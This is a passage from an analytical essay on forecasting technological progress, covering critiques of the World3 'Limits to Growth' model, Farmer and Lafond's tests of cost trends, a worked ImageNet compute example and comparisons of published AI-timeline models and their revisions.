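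The most detailed criticism came from the Science Policy Research Unit at the University of Sussex. Two contributors, Julien and Freeman (1974), objected in *Malthus in, Malthus out?* that the model held too much constant. In the model, industrial capital always lasts 14 years on average, each unit of industrial output always needs three units of capital, and people always consume 43% of industrial output. Several of these figures came from a single year. For instance, the division of investment between industry, services and agriculture came from a comparison of 58 countries in 1968.

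Small changes to such numbers had large effects. Meadows calculated that if industrial capital lasted 21 years instead of 14, the model would have shown a collapse in 1970. He took this as evidence that 14 was about right, but Julien and Freeman saw it as a reason to distrust a model that depended so heavily on a doubtful number.

The Sussex researchers then changed several parts of the model at once, assuming that people would exploit ocean resources, recycle more, make goods last longer, control pollution more strictly and grow more food. With these changes, population could keep growing until at least 2150. Julien and Freeman argued that pessimistic assumptions had produced a pessimistic result.

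*From The Limits to Growth to Greenhouse Gas Emissions Pathways* (Cassen and Cointe, 2022) describes a similar attack by the economist William Nordhaus on World2, the predecessor of World3. Neither model had prices, so scarcity could not make a resource more expensive and lead people to use less of it or find a substitute. Nordhaus complained that this treated humanity as "a population of insentient beings". Both he and the Sussex researchers found that slightly faster technological change could prevent the collapse.

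According to Cassen and Cointe, Meadows and colleagues denied ignoring technology and said they had built technological change into each relationship in the model. They had first sorted technologies into three groups: those already in use, those feasible but not yet established, and those not yet feasible. They left out the third group because they were uneasy about basing the future of society on technologies that nobody had invented and whose side effects nobody could assess.

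This rule is reasonable for deciding how much risk to take, but it biases forecasts because it assumes that future inventions will contribute nothing. Applied to chips in 1972, it would have excluded nearly every technique that later kept Moore's law going. Applying it to deep learning gives the fixed-method line, which assumes that researchers halve the error without discovering anything.

Hecox agreed with the critics that the model contained no process of social adaptation, but he noted that they never explained why they ignored the time it takes a society to recognise a slow-moving problem. If people notice it only when the damage is severe, they may adapt too late. Julien and Freeman largely conceded this, calling collapse one possible future and saying that a timely adjustment was not assured. MacNeil is harsher and argues that the Sussex group replaced one unsupported assumption with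 another, a "mathematical faith in socio-technical change".

Later events have not settled the argument. *Limits to the Growth Debate*, published in Resources in 1976, judged that the study's scientific foundations looked even weaker than four years earlier, and blamed its neglect of prices and known technologies. Resilience, a website about sustainability, reports that Graham Turner in the 2010s and Gaya Herrington in the early 2020s compared the standard run with real data and found a good fit. But in the standard run, industrial output starts to fall only in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s, so these comparisons mainly test the decades of growth, which few of the critics had disputed, and hardly test the collapse.

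The dispute is mainly useful for comparing methods. Moore's law is a record of what engineers achieved after they had adapted. Important parts of World3 were based on how the economy worked around 1968, with little information about how those relationships changed over time. A within-model scaling law also describes relationships at one point in time, while a field-wide trend is a record of results. Only the field-wide trend can therefore be defended on the grounds that it already reflects past adaptations.

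### Testing old forecasts

Researchers can estimate how often trends survive by forecasting the paths of many technologies from the data available at some past date, then comparing the forecasts with what happened. A few famous cases can't show this, because people remember the most spectacular successes and failures. Farmer and Lafond tested forecasts this way for the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals, televisions and beer. Most of the data came from a collection at the Santa Fe Institute, and many series covered only 15 or 20 years.

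Their forecasting rule was deliberately simple:

logarithm of next year's cost = logarithm of this year's cost + average yearly change + random shock

The rule projects costs forward using the average yearly change in the most recent years of data. It starts from the latest cost rather than from a line through all the past points, so a shock moves every later forecast. The main test made 6,391 forecasts, each based on only five yearly changes and looking up to 20 years ahead.

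If τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the average, the expected squared error grows in proportion to:

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast, which would cause errors even if the forecaster knew the true average change. The second term comes from error in estimating that average, and it grows with each year the forecaster extends the trend. The table gives the square root of this expression, which is the typical forecast error as a multiple of one year's normal random variation.

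| Years ahead | 5 yearly changes | 10 yearly changes | 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 7.7 | 6.7 |

The actual errors grew with the horizon much as this formula predicts, but they were about 1.4 times as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attributed the difference to correlation between the shocks, since an unusually good year tends to follow another good one. Correcting for this made the formula match the errors well. Forecasts also improved with longer records, up to the 16 years that Farmer and Lafond could test properly, which suggests that the underlying rates of progress were fairly steady. At horizons beyond 11 years, there were signs that progress was slightly slower than forecast.

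Farmer and Lafond included trends that changed abruptly, but the changes were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts. They used the method to predict that solar panels would probably keep getting about 10% cheaper each year, with a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013.

These are good results for extrapolation, but they depend on how Farmer and Lafond chose the technologies. They started with 66 and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole record. The 13 include crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year in their data. A forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies would be dropped. The tests therefore show how well trends continue in technologies that turned out to improve, which is an easier question than forecasters usually face.

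The tests also provide little evidence about what happens when an industry stops growing. Farmer and Lafond note that production of most of these technologies grew roughly exponentially for much of their development. Under such growth, a rule based on time and one based on cumulative production make nearly the same forecast, and in earlier work the two had performed about equally well. Their forecasts would diverge if production stalled, just as it would become easier to distinguish the effects of time and compute in deep learning if training budgets stalled.

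### Does deep learning meet the conditions?

Having only about a decade of usable data on deep learning limits forecasts less than one might expect. Many of the technologies in the tests had only slightly longer records, and simple forecasts worked for them. In the table, going from 10 yearly changes to 16 reduces the typical error of a five-year forecast by only about 6%.

The speed of progress is a bigger problem, because Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve quickly also improve more erratically. DNA sequencing, the fastest in their data, became about 2.3 times cheaper each year, and its random variation was more than three times that of transistors. If better methods really reduce the compute needed for a given result 2.7-fold a year, deep learning is improving faster than any of the 53 technologies they studied, even before counting cheaper chips.

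As a rough illustration, suppose the observed relation between speed and random variation also holds for deep learning. A forecaster with ten years of data would predict a gain of about 140-fold over the next five years, with a typical error of a factor of 16 in either direction. The real gain would have about a one-in-three chance of falling outside the range from 9-fold to 2,300-fold. Ordinary variation would produce this uncertainty even if researchers did not change how they work. The relation rests on only a few fast technologies, so the true figure for deep learning could be much smaller or larger.

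Deep learning also has no yearly record of efficiency like the transistor prices that Farmer and Lafond could look up, and researchers disagree about how fast methods have improved. An error in the estimated rate of improvement grows over time instead of averaging out. Over five years, the lowest central estimate, 1.7-fold a year, gives a 14-fold gain, while the highest, ninefold a year, gives a 59,000-fold gain.

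The argument for extrapolating long trends requires many past adaptations, and deep learning may not have had enough of them. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that most of the efficiency gain came from the Transformer, the record is better evidence of one very successful invention than of how regularly such inventions arrive. If the Transformer's share was much smaller, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the trend is more like Moore's law and there is much more reason to trust it.

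Changes in conditions have also been rare. Growth in the compute of the largest training runs slowed around 2018, export controls restricted Chinese labs from 2022, and reasoning models changed how developers use compute from 2024. None of these resembled a worldwide freeze in budgets. Lucas thought forecasters could learn how people respond to new conditions from earlier changes of the same kind, but there has been no earlier freeze to study.

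Finally, a forecast's reliability depends on what the forecaster extrapolates. The tests by Farmer and Lafond concern the falling cost of things that manufacturers could already make, such as a watt of solar capacity or a tonne of plastic. The closest equivalent in deep learning is the cost of matching a result that some model has already achieved. The forecast for a 5% error rate on ImageNet concerned a level of performance that no model had reached, and its price was calculated from a curve that nobody had tested at that level. The good record of cost trends therefore gives that forecast almost no support.

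## How should a forecaster build the response into a forecast?

Anyone who extends an old trend is already guessing how researchers will respond to rising costs, namely that they will respond as they did before. A forecaster can write that guess down, vary it and see how far the answer moves. This takes five steps:

1. State the condition. A forecast of 5% error by a certain year is incomplete unless the forecaster also states how fast compute will grow and whether anyone will still be trying to reach 5%.
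2. Find the date at which the trend becomes unaffordable. Dividing the yearly growth in compute by the yearly growth in compute per dollar gives the growth in cost, and from that the year in which the cost passes what anyone would plausibly pay.
3. Separate spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress, and check that no gain appears under two headings.
4. Choose a response for each. Budgets may freeze or jump, chip prices may rise with demand, and methods may improve faster because people need them or slower because they can't test them.
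5. Report a range, together with the assumption that moves the result most.

### A worked example

In 2022 Thompson and colleagues fitted a second regression to their 80 ImageNet models that included the year as well as compute:

log₁₀(error) = constant − 0.065 × log₁₀(compute) − 0.022 × year

Ten times the compute lowers the ImageNet error rate by about 14%, and a year of better methods lowers it by about 5%. Three years of better methods therefore lower the error rate about as much as ten times the compute, which is equivalent to a 2.2-fold gain in compute efficiency each year. Adding the year as a predictor raised the share of variation explained from 71% to 82%. These estimates come from models published up to 2022. Compute and methods improved together over that period, so the split between their effects is uncertain. The estimates illustrate the procedure here, and the results are not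 a current forecast for ImageNet.

Cutting error from 9% to 5% lowers log₁₀(error) by log₁₀(9/5) = 0.255. If methods stay the same, that takes 0.255 / 0.065 = 3.9 tenfold increases in compute, or about 8,500 times as much. If compute stays the same and methods keep improving at their old pace, it takes 0.255 / 0.022 = 11.6 years.

In the regression without the year, the same step takes only about 1,200 times as much compute, because this figure already includes the effect of better methods that arrived while compute was growing. A forecaster can use the 1,200 by itself, or the 8,500 from the regression with the year and a separate allowance for better methods.

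When both compute and methods change, the wait is:

years = 0.255 / (0.065 × log₁₀(yearly growth in compute) + 0.022 × r)

Here r measures how methods respond to rising costs. It is 1 if methods keep improving at the old pace, 1.5 if cost pressure raises their yearly gain by half, and 0.5 if a lack of compute for experiments halves it. If compute grows fourfold a year and r is 1, the field reaches 5% in about 4.2 years, using about 330 times the original compute.

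The forecast also depends on how much anyone will pay for the compute. Thompson and colleagues estimate that a model with 9% error costs roughly $1 million. If compute grows fourfold each year while chips become 1.5 times cheaper, costs grow 2.7-fold a year, and a model with 5% error costs about $60 million. A large company could easily afford this, but it might not want to spend so much on an image classifier. If nobody will pay more than $10 million, spending reaches that limit after 2.3 years. Compute then grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, and reaching 5% error takes 5.7 years in total.

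| Assumption | Years to 5% error | Compute needed by then |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grows fourfold a year, methods keep their pace | 4.2 | 330× |
| The same until a run costs $10 million, then a fixed budget | 5.7 | 100× |
| Compute stays flat, cost pressure raises the yearly gain by half | 7.7 | 1× |
| Compute stays flat, methods keep their pace | 11.6 | 1× |
| Compute stays flat, lack of compute halves the yearly gain | 23 | 1× |

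Flat compute is a stricter assumption than a frozen budget. A lab that spends $1 million every year still gets more operations as chips improve, and it would reach 5% in 7.6 years if methods kept improving at the old pace. The last three rows are therefore a better fit for a lab that can't get more chips at any price than for one whose investors have become cautious.

Choosing r is the hard part. To reach 5% in 4.2 years with flat compute, methods would have to become 8.7 times as efficient each year instead of 2.2 times, which is 2.8 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. The energy studies suggest a much smaller response, about 28% for a doubling of prices, which would lengthen the wait to about nine years. In the model of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, the yearly gain keeps shrinking for as long as compute stays flat, so even an r of 0.5 would eventually be too high.

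A fair summary of this example is four to 23 years, depending on whether compute keeps growing and, if it doesn't, on how methods respond. A forecaster who reported only 4.2 years with a margin for statistical error would hide most of the uncertainty. The statistical error is also large. The 95% interval for the exponent in this regression runs from 13.3 to 18.5, so compute alone would have to grow between 2,500-fold and 53,000-fold.

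### How existing models treat the response

Published models differ mainly in which quantities they take as inputs and which they calculate. Epoch AI's 2022 projection lets the growth of compute slow at an uncertain date. In Lu's 2026 model, the budget is constant and efficiency doubles at a given rate. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, calculates progress in methods from the inputs to research. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, goes furthest by also simulating investment.

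| Model | Growth of compute | Progress in methods | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Assumed, with an uncertain slowdown | Left out | Compute of the largest run in each year |
| Lu | Follows from a constant budget and assumed efficiency | Assumed, as part of overall efficiency | Loss over time |
| AI Futures Project | Assumed, slowing in later years | Calculated from experiments, labour and AI assistance | Dates of AI milestones |
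| *GATE* | Calculated from investment | Calculated from research spending | Automation and economic growth |

Epoch AI based its projection on two historical trends in training compute, which had doubled about every six months since 2010 and about every 20 months before that, roughly the pace of Moore's law. The fast trend can't last, so the projection needs a reversion date, when growth returns towards the slower pace. Epoch AI estimated this date by repeating Carey's affordability calculation with newer data. If the price of compute takes 12 years to fall tenfold, the fast trend can last about 8 more years. If it takes seven years and specialised chips help a little, the trend can last about 12 more years, and with the fastest improvements about 18. Epoch AI gave these scenarios weights of 75%, 20% and 5%, which it described as best guesses.

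Growth doesn't switch abruptly at the reversion date. In each simulated future, the growth rate is a weighted geometric mean of the fast and slow rates, and the weight on the fast one is:

w = exp(−t² / (2R²))

Here t is the number of years since 2022 and R is the number of years from 2022 to the reversion date. The weight starts at 1 and falls smoothly. Epoch AI says it reaches one half at the reversion date, but the formula gives 0.61.

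The median of Epoch AI's 10,000 simulated paths for training compute reaches about 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 2030 and 3 × 10^32 in 2040. It passes the middle estimate from *Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on how much training compute a transformative AI system might need, in August 2046, with a 95% interval from 2039 to 2060. Epoch AI called its figures "projections, not predictions". They account for how budgets respond to costs, but they leave out algorithmic progress and so don't cover how methods respond.

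The projection's median for 2025 was 8 × 10^25 FLOP and the top of its range was 1.4 × 10^26, but Grok 4, released that year, used about 5 × 10^26. Uncertainty about the reversion date explains little of this error, because even the earliest scenario hardly slows growth in the first three years. Most of the error must come from the starting level or the fast growth rate, which had seemed the safest parts of the projection.

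Lu asks what happens if the yearly budget of physical resources never changes. Efficiency, which here includes chips, arithmetic, model design and software, doubles β times a year. If C₀ is the compute the budget buys in the first year, the compute accumulated after t years is:

C(t) = C₀ × (1 + (2^(βt) − 1) / (β ln 2))

Lu puts this into the scaling law for language models. As a fraction of its starting value, the excess loss (the part above the floor) is:

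X(t) = (1 + (2^(βt) − 1) / (β ln 2))^(−κ)

Lu sets κ, the exponent in the power law by which excess loss falls as compute grows, at 0.063. Halving the excess loss then requires about 60,000 times as much compute, and the efficiency rate determines how long that takes.

| Efficiency doublings per year (β) | Excess loss left after 10 years | Years to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 60,000 |
| 0.5 (Moore's law) | 75% | 29 |
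| 0.75 (AlexNet comparison) | 69% | 20 |
| 4.1 (price of GPT-3.5's performance) | 18% | 4.2 |

This strongly supports Lu's conclusion that continued scaling needs repeated efficiency gains, at least if budgets are constant. But Lu assumes the rate of those gains rather than calculating it. The model doesn't let cost pressure raise β or a shortage of experiments lower it, so a forecaster who wants to include either effect has to choose a different β. The formula also adds up compute over all the years, as if a lab put all of it into one training run. This assumption matters little when efficiency doubles quickly, because most of the compute then comes from the last few years, but the result in the top row depends on it entirely.

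### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project's forecasters calculate how fast the efficiency of methods grows:

growth of efficiency = research effort / efficiency^b

The exponent b measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find. Research effort is experimental work multiplied by "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Experimental work combines coding labour and experimental compute. The elasticity of substitution between them is about 0.87 in the median case, so they are slight complements. As effective compute grows, AI systems take over more coding and then exceed human researchers' taste, which speeds up research.

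The AI Futures Project's model treats budgets as an input. It assumes that compute and human labour grow more slowly the further ahead it projects, which pushes late predicted dates even later. In the model, a shortage of compute slows research but doesn't redirect it towards saving compute, because the shares of compute for training, experiments and AI coding are fixed. Real labs can change those shares quickly, as OpenAI did when it moved research compute to AI coding.

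The forecasters have often revised their inputs. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI system reaches this milestone when the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The change came partly from new measurements of time horizons and partly from judgement. Kokotajlo had been impressed by a new model and cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

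The largest revision came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI had caused around 80% of the speedup. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%.

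The forecasters responded to the new estimate by keeping the model and discarding every simulated future that didn't match it. In the remaining futures, the median date for a "Superhuman AI Researcher" was February 2027. This milestone is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The median date was later when the futures also had to match a smaller speedup in May 2026. The forecasters also made several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They all now think the milestone will probably arrive in 2027, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown".

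Filtering is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise if the equations are right and only the parameters were off. If an equation is wrong, the few futures that pass the filter share the mistake and may match the new data for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of their error but reached no firm conclusion. The simpler extrapolations are therefore a useful check, and their rough agreement on 2027 or 2028 is more persuasive than the exact month from the filtered model. However, these extrapolations aren't independent, because several depend on information from the same company.

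That information is hard to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

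Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks of tidy tasks exaggerate what AI can do. In OpenAI's data on its own use of AI, the length of task completed with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This is evidence against forecasts based on time horizons, but weaker evidence against METR's estimate, because AI systems could speed up research considerably while handling only short pieces of it.

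Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a twofold speedup from extra labour rules out the strictest view of scarce compute, that a lack of experiments would already have stopped such gains. The speedup doesn't rule out a limit that appears later, or one that applies to methods which work only at larger scale. Anthropic's spending on compute was also rising steeply at the time, so the speedup is evidence of what AI researchers can do with a growing supply of chips. A forecaster still has to guess what they would do with a fixed supply.

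### Scoring a projection whose condition failed

A forecaster can excuse a failed conditional projection by pointing out that the condition didn't hold. One remedy is to forecast the condition too. Suppose that in 2022 someone gives a 20% chance that compute for ImageNet models will grow fourfold a year until 2026, and a 60% chance of reaching 5% error if it does. If compute grows more slowly than that, the 20% forecast earns a good score and the 60% forecast isn't scored. A forecaster whose conditions nearly always fail should report that, since those conditional projections have hardly been tested.

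A forecaster can also put the inputs that actually occurred into the same formula. The 4.2-year projection started from the 2022 record of 9% and pointed to 2026. By then most of the money had gone to language models, so fourfold growth in compute is the wrong input. But even with flat compute, four years of better methods at the old pace should have lowered the record to about 7.3%, and in May 2026 it was still 9.0%.

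This replay tests more than the original projection did because it corrects the compute. The formula still fails, so something else must have changed. Errors in the labels may have stopped the record from falling, or the yearly gain may have depended on many researchers competing to lower the record. If the second explanation is right, the coefficient of 0.022 always depended on what researchers were aiming for. That is why the first step of the procedure covers targets as well as compute.

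With a more complicated model, people can check each input separately. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes how John Crox did this in 2025 for Tom Davidson's updated version of Cotra's model, using Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Checking inputs can reveal that a forecast came out right because two errors cancelled, and people can do it before the final milestone.

Forecasters can also compare the pace of progress with what they predicted. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared their scenario's quantitative predictions with events and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. Yet in November the same group calculated that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. These findings can both be true, because the first measures how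 far AI had advanced and the second measures how much it was helping researchers. Forecasters need to choose their measure in advance, because otherwise they could pick whichever looked better.

The forecasters will need to treat the condition of no deliberate slowdown the same way. If companies agree to slow down in 2027 and no Superhuman AI Researcher appears, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that limiting research on AI capabilities to 15% of companies' compute from January 2027 would delay the outcome by about a year. If such a cap came into force, the forecasters could make their date a year later and still test the forecast, though the length of the delay is a rough estimate.

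### Early signs that behaviour is changing

A forecast that relies on researchers adapting to rising costs should name signs that would show the adaptation starting. Budgets are likely to change first, then the experiments they pay for, and only later the methods those experiments produce, so a forecaster can look for these signs before the trend breaks.

| Indicator | Researchers are adapting well | Scarcity is holding them back |
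|---|---|---|
| Share of compute for experiments | Stays level or rises as final training runs stop growing | Falls because customers and final runs take priority |
| Experimental compute | Total growth slows, but researchers learn as much from smaller tests | Total growth slows, and researchers postpone tests they consider necessary |
| Cost of a fixed result, at constant chip prices | Falls faster than before | Falls more slowly than before |

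The first two are hard to observe from outside because companies rarely publish how they divide their compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that AI companies report this regularly and that independent auditors check the reports. Larsen and Dean give an invented example in which a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. They aim to slow AI development, but the same reports would help forecasters, especially if companies separated final training runs from experiments. Otherwise, a lab could cut its experiments by half while keeping the 64% constant.

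Cost at fixed performance is the most direct measure of the three, and researchers can estimate it without company accounts, as Hernandez and Brown did for AlexNet. They need to count operations or adjust for chip prices, and repeat the comparison at several scales. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* (2026) that OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its pre-trained models improved over time and has asked other companies to do the same. To measure efficiency from this record, forecasters would also need to know how much compute each model took.

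A forecaster can easily misread a change in a single indicator. If a lab's final training runs stop growing, the lab may have run out of money, or it may have found that the same chips are more useful for experiments. The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance would distinguish these explanations, though perhaps only a year or two later.

### Does the extra structure help?

Each response a forecaster adds to a model requires another number that the data barely support. The ImageNet formula requires r, Epoch AI's projection requires weights for its scenarios, and the AI Futures Project's forecast requires estimates of research taste and many other quantities. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that people strongly disagree about whether time horizons will grow faster than exponentially as effective compute rises, and that this can lead to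 vastly different predictions. With enough such numbers, a forecaster can produce almost any date and adjust the model after each surprise without admitting that it failed. The simple cost rule that Farmer and Lafond tested had almost nothing to adjust, and it performed well.

A forecast that leaves out r still assumes a value for it. Someone who extends the old ImageNet trend through a freeze in compute has set r to 1, which is no better supported than 0.5 or 1.5. When r is written into the formula, readers can see that the answer varies from 7.7 years to 23 depending on the value chosen, and researchers can see what to measure.

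A simpler model isn't necessarily more accurate. In February 2026, METR published Thomas Kwa's simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model, with only eight parameters. It forecast 99% automation of AI research and development around 2032. If the November forecasts are right, that date was several years too late, and the more complicated model's forecast was also too late.

The reply justifies a parameter only if it noticeably changes the result and someone could measure it before the forecast's target date. In the ImageNet example, the answer depends on r, and a controlled experiment could estimate it. A parameter that fails either condition only makes the model harder to check. A forecaster can guard against adding such parameters by publishing the plain extrapolation next to the structured forecast and scoring both. The two should nearly agree for a date well before the trend becomes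 unaffordable. If they don't, the forecaster should explain which added assumption is responsible.
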